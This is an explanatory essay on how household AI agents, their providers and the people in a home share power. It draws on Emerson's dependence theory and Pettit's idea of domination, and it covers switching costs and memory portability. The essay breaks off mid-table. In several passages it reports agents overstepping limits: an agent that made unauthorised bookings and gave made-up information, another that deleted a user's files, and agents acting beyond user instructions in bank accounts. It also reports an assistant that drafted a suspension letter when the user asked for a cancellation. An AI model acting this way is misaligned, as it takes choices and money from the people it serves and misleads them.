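# Power between AI agents, their providers and the people whose homes and money they manage

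## What household agents do and what they can reach

A household agent is an AI system that acts for a person at home, with access to some of their money, messages, schedule or devices. People use these agents to order groceries, keep the family calendar, answer email and argue with customer service. The best known is Muse, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, released in the United States on 8 September 2026. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) cites posts from early users who said it had cancelled forgotten subscriptions and negotiated a lower internet bill.

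Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by late October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Muse has a free tier, so the number who have connected a bank account or a front-door lock may be far smaller. Meta opened the service to the United Kingdom on 24 November (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*).

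An agent differs from a chatbot in that it can take the last step itself. A chatbot can draft a complaint to the gas company for a person to send, while an agent can read the company's message, work out a reply and send it. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses much the same example to explain the difference. According to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American nonprofit FinRegLab, a person sets a broad goal and the agent splits it into steps, looks up new information as it goes, uses tools such as a web browser, and carries out the steps with little or no further instruction. The study adds that some firms also use the word "agent" for chatbots that only give financial advice, so a product's label is a poor guide to what it can do.

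A standing payment order also acts while nobody is watching, but it follows a single instruction, such as paying the landlord 900 on the first of the month. If the rent goes up, the order still pays 900. An agent with the goal "keep the rent paid and avoid overdrafts" has to check the balance, look at upcoming bills and perhaps move money out of savings, which is one of the household uses that Quick and colleagues expect. Unlike someone who sets up a standing order, the person who gives an agent a goal doesn't know in advance exactly what it will do, and has to check afterwards to find out. The same request may also lead to different steps on different days, because language models produce their output partly by chance.

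Agents like Muse also take the initiative. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, remembers preferences between sessions and makes unrequested suggestions, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). One of Meta's promotional pictures shows Muse offering to order Halloween costumes.

### One household, and the companies around it

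In an invented household, Ana and Ben share a bank account. Ben chose the agent, installed it on his phone and connected it to the account, his email, the family calendar, the heating and the front-door lock. Ana's mother, whose memory is failing, lives with them, and the agent reminds her to take her tablets.

Ben is the administrator, the person in the home who set up the agent and controls its settings. Ana and her mother are affected members, which means the agent affects their lives but they do not control its settings. Ana is an affected member even though the money in the account is as much hers as Ben's, and even if she talks to the agent every day.

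Products of this kind are designed for one user. Meta gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in its data centres that holds the agent and the user's data, and one user's agent cannot reach another's. But Ben's machine also holds information about Ana, and she did not have to do anything for it to get there. Her messages to Ben are in his mailbox, her appointments are in the calendar and her spending is in the account.

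The provider is the company that runs the agent and can change it, set its price, suspend it or withdraw it. The provider also has its own business interests. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge shops a fee when Muse helps complete a sale.

Outside businesses, such as banks, shops and booking sites, also decide whether to deal with the agent. Amazon has blocked Muse from its website, telling users that "unauthorized AI" breaks its conditions of use. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). An agent's reach therefore depends on these businesses as well as on what Ben allows. If his agent books a table through Resy, Ben risks losing his account.

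### How an agent gets access

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password. Ben gives the agent his bank username and password, and it logs in as him through an ordinary browser. It can then see and do everything he can on the bank's website.

Budgeting apps used to get their data through go-between firms called data aggregators, which collected customers' logins and copied the figures off the bank's web pages, a practice known as screen scraping. Quick and colleagues describe a gradual move to data connections, where the customer signs in at the bank and the outside company gets a token, a digital pass that opens only part of the account. Contracts between the bank and the aggregator limit how often the company may fetch data, whereas scraping has no such limits. By 2022, at least 100 million Americans had let an outside company read their financial data.

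Muse keeps passwords in a store that the agent can use but cannot read (PPC Land, 2026). This makes the passwords less likely to leak, but it does not reduce what the agent can do once it has logged in.

A read-only data connection reduces what an agent can reach. The AI company Anthropic uses one for the finance feature of its assistant Claude. The customer signs in to the bank through Plaid, a service that links apps to banks, and approves read-only access, so Claude never receives the password. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) lists what Claude can then see: the name of the bank, each account's name, type, last digits and balance, how much credit the customer has, and up to two years of transactions. Claude cannot move any of the money. Two years of transactions still reveal a great deal about a person, and on a joint account half of them may be the other account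 holder's.

For shopping there are one-use cards. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly. For the others, Link issues a virtual card number that works only for the purchase in question. Link's help page sets out the steps:

1. The agent finds the item, goes to the checkout and sends Link a spend request with a maximum amount.
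2. The user approves or refuses with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey. A password will not do.
3. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a card number for that one purchase. The agent never sees the real card.
4. If nobody answers in time, the request lapses and no charge follows.

A daily limit applies, and disconnecting the agent cancels any open cards. However, the user approves only the amount, and is still responsible for the purchase if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed.

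The last way agents can reach into a household is through device controls. Muse asks for access to smart-home apps alongside email, calendar, financial and health apps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Through such an app, an agent can send the same commands as the owner's phone, such as unlocking the door, turning down the heating or switching on a camera. These commands affect anyone in the house, and some of their effects, such as a cold night, can't be reversed.

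An agent that can read Ben's mailbox may be able to get into accounts that he never meant to connect, because many websites send password resets by email. An agent can also cause damage outside the account that the user connected. According to Axios, Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and then watched it delete files from her Mac.

### Four levels of access

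It helps to sort what an agent may do into four levels. An electricity bill shows the difference.

| Level | What the agent does with the bill | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sees the bill and the bank balance, and answers questions about them | Everything else |
| Recommending | Points out that the price has gone up and proposes a cheaper tariff | Chooses, and makes the switch |
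| Acting after approval | Fills in the form for the new tariff, then stops | Says yes or no |
| Acting alone | Switches the tariff | Notices afterwards, perhaps |

An approval step is a point where the agent must stop until a person says yes. An agent can have a different level of access for each connection. Ben's agent, for example, might only read the bank account, ask before it buys anything and adjust the heating without asking.

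The boundaries are unclear in places. An agent that reads forty transactions and mentions three has already chosen which ones Ben will look at. A single approval can also cover many later actions. Muse's permissions can apply to one transaction, a whole service or a period of time, and lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before go ahead without asking again. Ben has in some sense approved those actions, but the agent acts alone when it carries them out.

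A read-only connection to the bank restricts the agent even if it misunderstands an instruction, because the limit is built into the connection. If Ben shares his password instead, the bank restricts the agent only as much as it restricts him, and whether the agent asks before acting depends entirely on how its provider built it.

### Where current products stand

The finance features of the large chatbots only read financial data and make some recommendations. Anthropic released Personal Finance in Claude on 5 November 2026, as a beta for paying subscribers in the US. It adds up spending, lists the bills due before payday and points out duplicate charges. OpenAI had begun letting users connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT in May, starting with US subscribers on its Pro plan. Quartz (2026) reports that these connections cover more than 12,000 financial institutions and are also read-only.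 The blogger Reece (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities but cannot see full account numbers or change anything. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet.

Claude and ChatGPT may be able to do more than read information, depending on which features are switched on. In 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an agent that could buy things once the user approved, and trained it to refuse bank transfers. In May 2026 a company called Era listed a connector in Anthropic's directory. Connectors are add-ons that link Claude to outside services. Era's press release, Financial IT's *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory* (2026), promises that users can have Claude act on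 their finances and see real changes in their accounts, though this is a vendor's description of its own product. Ana can therefore tell little from the assistant's name about what Ben has switched on.

Muse covers all four levels. It reads whatever the user connects and makes suggestions unprompted. It stops for approval before sending an email or completing a purchase, and a separate program called Sentinel enforces this. By default, it does ordinary web browsing without approval. A user can also let it read email but not send it.

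Muse has not always worked as designed. *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in November Meta employees told the company that Muse had taken actions they did not request and had given them made-up information. Their complaints included an unauthorised booking and access to private apps. Complaints from staff don't show how often this happens to ordinary users, but they do show that an agent can act without asking when its user expected it to ask.

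Amazon's Alexa started with devices in the home rather than accounts. It has controlled lights and thermostats by voice command for about a decade, and Alexa+, the version built on large language models that Amazon announced in February 2025, also handles errands such as booking a table. When someone tells Alexa to turn on a lamp, the command also serves as approval, and usually anyone within earshot can give it. A routine that locks the door at eleven every night acts without a new command, but it is closer to a standing order than to an agent because a person set the action in advance.

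In April 2025, Amazon began testing "Buy for Me", which buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon. Amazon does this while keeping Meta's agent out of its own shop. Quick and colleagues found that the shopping tools of that period seemed to need the customer's consent to each purchase, so these tools count as acting after approval.

### Agents inside bank accounts

Much of what agents do with money happens outside these arrangements. On 22 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large American banks were detecting AI agents they had never vetted working inside customers' accounts. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop* that the banks trying to contain the risk include Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo.

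Agents usually get into bank accounts by logging in with a username and password the customer gave them. Most banks require the human customer to log in, so this breaks their rules even though the customer wanted it. Mills told CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that this is what happened in "a lot of cases". The report also describes, more briefly, agents tracked by some banks that phoned call centres or appeared to act independently of what the user had told them.

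That last claim needs care because Mills relies on unnamed people and gives no counts, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The same sources said many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Those banks never saw the user's instructions, so they would struggle to know whether an agent went beyond them. The finding about shared passwords is much firmer and fits the banks' later actions. Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it.

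If Ben's agent logs in to Ana and Ben's joint account with the right password, the login looks to the bank like Ben's. Ana also has trouble telling from the statement whether Ben or his agent made a purchase. If the agent paid through Link, the statement may show "LINK" before the shop's name or just the shop's name, and the log of what the agent did is in Ben's Link account.

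## Power, dependence, leverage and domination

Ben's agent reads the family's messages, pays the bills and can lock the front door. Whether that gives anyone power over Ana, or over Ben, depends on things that a list of permissions leaves out, such as what each of them could do if the agent stopped working and who could turn it against them. Four terms help to sort this out:

- Dependence is how much a party needs what another party controls, given how well it could get the same thing elsewhere.
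- Power is the amount of resistance that one party could overcome in another.
- Leverage is the ability to get concessions from another party by making it worse off, or by being able to.
- Domination is exposure to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

Power, dependence, leverage and domination often go together, but they don't have to. A stranger with a secret copy of Ana's door key can walk in whenever he likes, though she needs nothing from him and he has never asked her for anything.

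### Power as the other side of dependence

The definitions of dependence and power follow the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*. Emerson thought it a mistake to rank people as powerful or powerless, since the same person can dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. In his account, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls. It falls with how easily B can get that thing elsewhere, counting what the alternatives would cost. He fixed only these directions and left the exact formula to experiment. His central claim is an equation:

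Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

A second equation gives B's power over A, because A usually needs something from B too. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. Suppose that Ben badly wants the bills paid on time and that his only alternative is to spend Sunday evenings paying them himself. The provider wants his business but has millions of other users, so it has much more power over him than he has over it.

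This power can go unnoticed for years because it shows only when A demands something B would rather not give. Equal dependence doesn't cancel it, since two people who need each other badly can each get the other to do a great deal.

A weaker party can also adapt to a demand without becoming any less dependent. If Ben dislikes letting the provider keep his messages, he may come to feel that privacy never mattered much to him. Emerson calls this cost reduction. The demand hurts less, but Ben is as open as before to the next one. To change the relation itself, somebody has to change what one side wants or what else it could turn to, which gives four possibilities:

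1. The weaker party wants the thing less. Ben goes back to a paper calendar and keeps the agent for groceries. This works, but he gives up part of what he wanted the agent for.
2. The weaker party finds other sources. Ben sets up a second agent, or moves the bills to his bank's own payment service.
3. The stronger party comes to want the relation more. Emerson was thinking of prestige, which costs little to give and which many people value highly. Praise is worth little to a company, so the nearest equivalent is money. If the provider earns a fee on each purchase, it loses more when a heavy shopper leaves. But Ben may become more dependent himself as he hands over more of the shopping.
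4. The stronger party loses its alternatives. Emerson's example is workers who organise, so that an employer can no longer play one off against another. Users could bargain with a provider as a group. At home, Ana and her mother could both refuse to put anything in the family calendar until Ben shares the settings, and he can't keep a family calendar alone.

An agent can also upset the balance of power between two people. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with, until a third moves in nearby and befriends one of them. The befriended child now needs his old playmate less and slowly starts to get his way. A household agent could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If it takes over shopping and planning that Ana used to do, Ben needs her less, while she needs him as much as before.

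### Leverage and outside options

In bargaining, a party's outside option is what it gets if the two sides fail to agree. Emerson's example is an employee who could easily move to another job and so depends less on the current employer. That lower dependence gives the employee leverage.

Suppose the agent saves Ben work that he values at 60 a month, and he pays 20 for it. He is 40 better off than with no agent. The most the provider could charge before he did better by leaving depends on what else he could have:

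| Ben's best alternative | What he would gain from it each month | Highest price at which he would stay |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good rival at 20 | 40 | 20 |
| A weaker rival, worth 50 to him, at 20 | 30 | 30 |
| No rival, so he does the work himself | 0 | 60 |

The agent and its value to Ben are the same in every row. Only the alternative differs, and this difference raises the highest price from 20 to 60.

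Ben has some leverage too. If serving him costs the provider 5 a month, it loses 15 a month if he leaves, so it would rather accept any price above 5 than lose him. With the weaker rival available, both sides do better at any price between 5 and 30 than if he leaves. An even split of the gain would put the price at 17.50. But a company that charges everyone the same price doesn't negotiate with Ben, so he can only accept it or leave.

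A party can also gain leverage by making the other side's alternative worse. Suppose the provider refuses to let Ben take his saved preferences with him, so the weaker rival is now worth only 40 to him. He would gain 20 by moving, so the provider can charge up to 40 without improving anything. It could instead ask for wider access to his email. The money, time and knowledge that a customer would lose by leaving are called switching costs, and they are a large part of a provider's leverage.

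Leverage always involves a concession that someone might refuse. But a provider can also change the agent's behavior overnight without asking Ben for anything. Domination describes that case better.

### Pettit and the kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an idea of freedom from the Roman republic, where the opposite of a free person was a slave who lived at the will of a *dominus*, or master. The standard example is a kind master who leaves his slaves alone. Pettit concludes that this master still dominates them, because he could start interfering whenever he chose. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, these slaves would be largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the example of a slave who avoids trouble by learning to read his master's moods. Under the same definition, he would become freer as he got better at pleasing his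 master, which seems wrong.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent's settings could allow all four kinds of interference. For example, Ben could have the agent block Ana's payment or tell her falsely that the account is empty. He dominates her in that choice if he can interfere more or less at will, even if he never does.

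Pettit treats such a power as a serious wrong only if it affects what he calls basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, communicating with others and gaining access to material resources. Control over Ana's bank account would count, but control over her playlist hardly would. He considers people protected enough, even if imperfectly, when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

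Ana can be dominated without knowing it, for instance if she has no idea that Ben's app can lock her out. But on Pettit's account, Ben must know about the feature to dominate her. Until he notices it, he has the means to interfere but not the power. This is slightly odd, because Ben could make Ana less free just by looking through the settings menu.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a power unchecked. On one view, effective rules that everyone concerned knows about are enough to check it. If the provider published its grounds for suspending accounts and a court enforced them, that would help even if no customer had a say in writing them. Pettit holds instead that the people affected must control the power themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob interferes with her,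 but on terms she set. An agent that holds back Ana's savings for a day would be in Bob's position if she had asked for the delay, but not if Ben had.

### Objections to Pettit's account

The best-known objection is that, on this view, everyone is dominated, because enough people acting together could always stop anyone from doing almost anything. The provider, the bank and the phone company, for example, could together shut Ana out of most of her life. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, nobody can escape it and the complaint loses its point.

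Pettit replies that Kolodny fails to distinguish the power to interfere with Ana that an existing agent already has from the mere risk that some agent will one day gain such a power. A group dominates her only when its members can already count on each other. In Pettit's example, a café is full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would back him if he told a customer to leave. The companies in Ana's life have no such understanding with each other.

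This deals fairly well with imaginary alliances, but less well with a single strong person. A muscular neighbour really could hurt Ana, however gentle he is. The usual answer is that he can't do it at will, because the police and the courts could punish him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes this as a shift from what is physically possible to what someone can do without risking punishment. The shift also helps with household agents, since Ben could always have bolted the door by hand. It is more useful to ask whether the agent lets him do it from work, unseen, and with less chance of being held accountable.

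Other critics think that only the likelihood of harm matters. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat any of the smaller children but is known to beat only the black ones. It seems strange to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Pettit's side can accept that the black children are worse off and still hold that all of them live under his power. Republicans also insist that although improving a master's character and reducing his power can both make harm unlikely, only reducing his power makes anyone freer. On this view, people are freer if their agent is never connected to the door lock, but not if it is connected and trained not to misuse it.

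Kolodny himself proposes that people mainly object to ranking below another person, which he calls subordination. A company can't subordinate Ana in this sense because it isn't a person, but Ben can. Pettit replies with the example of Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If rank were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well-meaning, even though the law would still leave Nora under his control. Pettit seems right about Nora, and his point also explains how Ben can be a considerate husband and still have too much control over the agent.

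Andreas Schmidt argues that people with equal power can still dominate each other. He describes two equally quick gunslingers, each able to kill the other. Ana and Ben are in a milder version of that position if each can empty their joint account. Some philosophers reply that domination requires unequal standing, so such cases involve only mutual danger.

### What can occur without power

Reliance means counting on something to work. Ana's mother relies on the agent to remind her to take her tablets, but she hardly depends on it if a pill box with an alarm would work just as well.

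Information asymmetry means that one side knows something relevant that the other doesn't. A hotel knows which of its rooms are noisy, but a guest who can choose from ten other hotels doesn't depend on it. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe a related gap, in which both sides were present but only one can recall what happened. In one of their scenarios, a customer disputes a subscription change and the provider quotes old conversations that the customer has no record of. They argue that this gap is a source of power even if the company never exploits it. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test these claims. In Emerson's terms, the log gives the provider power to the extent that Ben needs it and can't get it elsewhere, so letting him download it would remove much of that power.

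People can manipulate others who don't depend on them. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) discusses a short film in which a family at a restaurant wears smart glasses. Each of them sees a different virtual waiter, which reads their expressions to sell them more. The family doesn't depend on the restaurant, since they could have eaten somewhere else. Manipulation overlaps with domination, because Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as a form of interference. But a shop that fakes a countdown timer and then pays a heavy fine has manipulated people without having an unchecked power to do so. And the kindly master can dominate people while being completely honest with them.

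### Four test cases

Ben's standing order pays his landlord 900 each month. Ben relies on it, but he could make the payment by hand in two minutes, so he depends on it very little. The order can only pay 900, so it has no power to interfere with him. The bank and the landlord have power over Ben, but they had it before he set up the order.

A benevolent agent that could lock the door but never does is a harder case. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that a superintelligent AI would dominate humanity however friendly it was, just as the pets of kind owners are still pets. On this view, people would be free only if the AI *could not* act against them. Sparrow's argument is about a machine that could defeat any attempt to limit it, and Ben's agent is not such a machine if he can disconnect the lock in a minute. But Ana can't change the settings,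 so if she also has no ordinary key, someone has the power to lock her out.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that a perfectly good God doesn't exist. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of the argument's premises. The comparison suggests that some things might be worth accepting domination for, though it doesn't show that a friendly AI wouldn't dominate anyone. A smart lock isn't a good reason to accept domination, because letting it also open with an ordinary key would keep the convenience and remove most of the power over the resident.

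The third case is a provider that never uses its right to suspend accounts. Emerson and Pettit agree that an unused power is still a power. Ben might not dispute a wrong charge because he is afraid of losing his account, and the provider would then have benefited from its leverage without making a threat. Whether it also dominates him depends on what suspension would cut off and who could reverse it. Losing only a recipe planner would be trivial, but losing the means of paying the rent would be serious unless a court or regulator could quickly make the provider restore his access.

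A user with three equally good agents depends on none of them in particular. No provider can raise its price above the others' without losing her, so none has much leverage. But if all three agents can move money, any of them could empty her account, and having good replacements wouldn't prevent that. Philosophers have disagreed about whether someone in her position is dominated. In his early work, Frank Lovett held that a person who can leave easily is probably too independent to be dominated, whereas Pettit thinks that even a mugger briefly dominates his victim. It would be safer for her to give only one agent access to her account and keep the other two in reserve.

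She may also depend on having *some* agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how nineteenth-century American labour reformers complained that workers could leave any particular boss but still had to work for one. Similarly, if landlords and clinics came to deal only with agents, she would still need an agent even if she could choose among three.

### Can software hold power if it wants nothing?

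An obvious objection is that a household agent has no will of its own, so talk of its power is only a figure of speech. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further and argue that automated decisions in government can make people freer, because they remove the discretion of officials. As Hamilton (2025) explains in *Digital Domination*, they reason that algorithms can't dominate because they have no intentions, and that hunger and pride don't affect their decisions. The argument has some merit. An agent that divides the housekeeping money by a fixed rule could leave Ana less exposed to Ben's moods, provided that Ben can't change the rule. Sparks and Jayaram similarly accept that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the results, because otherwise the software may simply carry out its makers' will.

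Emerson's equation implies that the agent has power over Ben, because he depends on it whether or not it wants anything. But if the agent wants nothing, it doesn't depend on Ben, so the equation implies that he has no power over it, even though he can switch it off. Emerson was describing relations in which both sides have goals. Here it is more useful to ask who could use the agent to interfere with whom.

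The provider can interfere because it can change or suspend the agent. Pettit counts a company as an agent, since it pursues goals and makes decisions as a body. Lazar (2024) uses the term *Automatic Authorities* for computer systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options are. Ben, as the administrator, can also interfere by reading Ana's messages or cutting off her spending through the agent. If he did this as a pattern, it could amount to coercive control. An intruder who has Ben's login has the same power, but by Pettit's distinction a thief who might steal it next year is only a risk. The objection fails because the provider, the administrator and the intruder each have a will as well as the power to interfere.

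That leaves an agent that pursues an aim of its own. Pettit defines an agent in general as a system that can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances change, guided by its picture of those circumstances. Software that keeps the rent paid by checking balances and moving savings seems to meet this definition, though a standing order doesn't. The definition doesn't include feelings, or desires in any richer sense. But Pettit also requires a dominator to know its own power, and in earlier work, which Hamilton quotes, he describes unjust interference as "more or less intentional". An agent can list the door lock among its tools, but it is unsettled whether that amounts to knowing its power, or whether its plans amount to intentions.

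The question matters in practice when an AI agent does something nobody asked for, as Meta's staff said Muse did when it made an unauthorised booking. The user loses a choice, but perhaps no person or company meant to take it away. Some philosophers would say that the system itself dominates, and they point to warehouses where an algorithm cuts workers' hours and nobody will hear an appeal. Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents, such as people and companies, can dominate, and that systems are their means of doing so. On their view, Ana might have nobody to accuse of domination, but she could still complain to whoever could put things right, such as the state.

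It is also unclear how much a provider has to know. The provider knows that its software can lock doors, but it may never have heard of Ana.

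## How dependence grows and what leaving costs

On the day Ben installs the agent, he could remove it and lose only an evening's work. After two years, removing it might mean missed bills, a calendar that nobody in the house fully understands and weeks of explaining the family's habits to a replacement. Ben comes to depend on the agent in small steps, each of which saves him time.

### The agent learns the household

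At first the agent makes many mistakes, such as ordering the wrong milk or booking a plumber for an afternoon when nobody is home. Ben corrects it, and it stores what he tells it. After a year it has a description of the household that no one living there could write down, which is much of the reason it does better than a new agent would.

*Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) treats this kind of memory as a joint product. The person supplies experience and corrections, the company supplies the engineering, and the memory goes out of date if either side stops. Copying it takes almost no effort, but keeping it accurate takes continued work. Each time the family's life changes, Ben puts more of that work into the memory held by one provider.

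The provider also has a far better record of this history than Ben does, a gap that Dorri and Zwick call "memory power asymmetry". The provider's memories last longer, are more accurate, are easier to search, and link up better across different parts of life. Between two people, forgetting limits memory in all four ways. For example, Ana may remember one unkind thing Ben said in 2019, but she can't search her memory for every unkind thing he has said.

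Dorri and Zwick describe four ways in which this memory turns into power. The company's software can select which past episodes to bring up. Its log can become the official version of what happened. The log can also accumulate a record of the user's weak points. And the user may come to need the memory to function, while the company doesn't need the user's memory. The last of these matters most when a user wants to leave, because they lose the memory if they can't take it with them.

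These mechanisms are untested, as is Dorri and Zwick's prediction that a little AI memory improves people's well-being but a lot reduces it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a long history can work against the person it describes. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six AI models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then changed course and asked for a message carrying out the new decision. The models supplied a usable message in 197 of 270 runs. Without the earlier discussion, the five models Yang retested wrote all 130 messages.

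In another of Yang's experiments, 60 people asked a scripted assistant for a letter cancelling an investment and got one that only suspended it. Forty-five sent it, and 11 of those said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The investment was imaginary and participants could not edit the letter themselves, so the rate in real life may be much lower. Still, the result suggests that Ben should read the letter when he tells his agent to cancel a policy he has renewed for years.

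### The household stops practising

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of them, and the other group solved 74%.

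The true gap was probably smaller, because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could meet this cutoff by copying from the assistant. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. They also found worse unaided performance in reading comprehension.

Participants who mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the later problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. People chose for themselves how to use it, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. But using a household agent is much more like asking for answers than asking for hints, since Ben uses it so that he doesn't have to take part.

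People may also fail to notice the loss. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their assisted scores overstated their ability. If the same is true at home, a smoothly running household is poor evidence that Ben could run it himself.

These experiments lasted minutes and mostly concerned learning, but Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

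Ben may lose track of what he has to pay, though he is unlikely to forget how to make a bank transfer. If the agent has handled the home insurance from the start, he may never have known that it renews in March. A list of bills on paper would fill most of this gap in his knowledge.

### Other people adapt to the agent

Jesse Genet, a mother of seven near Los Angeles, uses a team of agents to order groceries, handle paperwork and plan lessons for her children, according to Moneywise's *‘Mommy is talking to her robot’*. After each class she records a voice note and an agent adjusts the next lessons, so the children's schooling now depends partly on software they didn't choose.

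Similar arrangements could build up around Ben's agent. The school might send its dates to the calendar the agent manages, Ana might stop keeping a shopping list because the agent has one, and her mother might stop using her pill box. To leave, Ben would have to get several other people to change their habits, and some of them may have forgotten how they managed before.

Ana may come to rely on the agent as much as Ben does, but she has to persuade him if she wants the household to stop using it. Evidence for this step comes from individual households like Genet's, so it is hard to say how common it is.

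### How much of the memory can move

People who switch chatbots can now carry over more than they could in December 2025, when Dorri and Zwick described a user who switches as starting again from a blank slate. In March 2026, Google released tools for importing memories and chats from other AI apps into Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots now let people download their conversations, that Google and Meta accept chat files from rivals, and that Claude accepts a summary.

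To move a summary from ChatGPT to Claude, the user copies a ready-made request from Claude into ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. ChatGPT writes out what it has stored about the user, who then pastes the result into Claude. Moving whole chats to Gemini may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

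Chen and colleagues argue that no company with an established customer base will voluntarily make memory portable. The import tools partly fit this argument, because Google and Anthropic built them to bring customers in. The model also predicts that portability gives the person a memory describes less reason to keep it up to date, because they are more exposed when it is used in more places.

Moving to another assistant or model can also lose information. *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide) found that preferences transferred quickly, but old chats needed prompting and some nuance was lost. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested for such losses with 48 invented histories and two small models. When each model worked from notes the other had written, one model's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and the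 other's fell by about 13. Facts stored in a fixed format transferred with almost no change.

Most of the errors with notes came from details that the first model had left out. Goyal and Ray rewrote the notes, but this did not restore the new model to 90% of its normal performance in any of the 48 cases. With the original history, they reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. Ben would therefore be wise to keep the original messages as well as the summary.

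An agent's working records are harder to move than chats. Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) lists material that providers return only in encrypted form or keep on their own servers, such as condensed versions of long sessions and instructions passed between agents. Earendil builds tools for developers and stands to benefit from open formats, but anyone who uses these services can check the list.

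Computing charges are a smaller obstacle to switching providers than the initial price difference suggests. Providers keep recently processed text ready for reuse and charge much less for it. A customer who switches loses this discount until the new provider has processed the text. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compares two services and puts the cost of sending a long history to the new one at about 26 times the cost of continuing with the old one. Without the discount, the old service would have charged even more than the new one to process that history.

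Much of what Ben has set up is separate from the agent's memory. He has to once again connect his bank, set the spending limits and grant permission to open the front door. This is tedious but sensible, since a thief who stole a file carrying those permissions could use them to take his money or enter his home.

Many people already use more than one chatbot. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and found that four in five had tried a second assistant and about 43% used different ones for different tasks. Keeping a second household agent ready takes more work, because it can't help in an emergency unless its own connections are already set up.

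### A switching calculation

Suppose that an equally good rival exists, that moving to it would take Ben 20 hours, and that he values his time at $30 an hour. Moving costs him $600. If he looks one year ahead, his current provider can charge up to $50 a month more than the rival before leaving pays:

Highest extra monthly charge = cost of leaving ÷ months he looks ahead = $600 ÷ 12 = $50

If he looked two years ahead, the limit would be $25. People who think only about the next few months are therefore easier to overcharge.

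The 20 hours cover the move itself. Ben may also spend eight hours over the following months teaching the new agent things the old one knew, and two bills may be missed during the change.

| Cost of leaving | Amount | Running total | Highest extra charge per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours to move, at $30 an hour | $600 | $600 | $50 |
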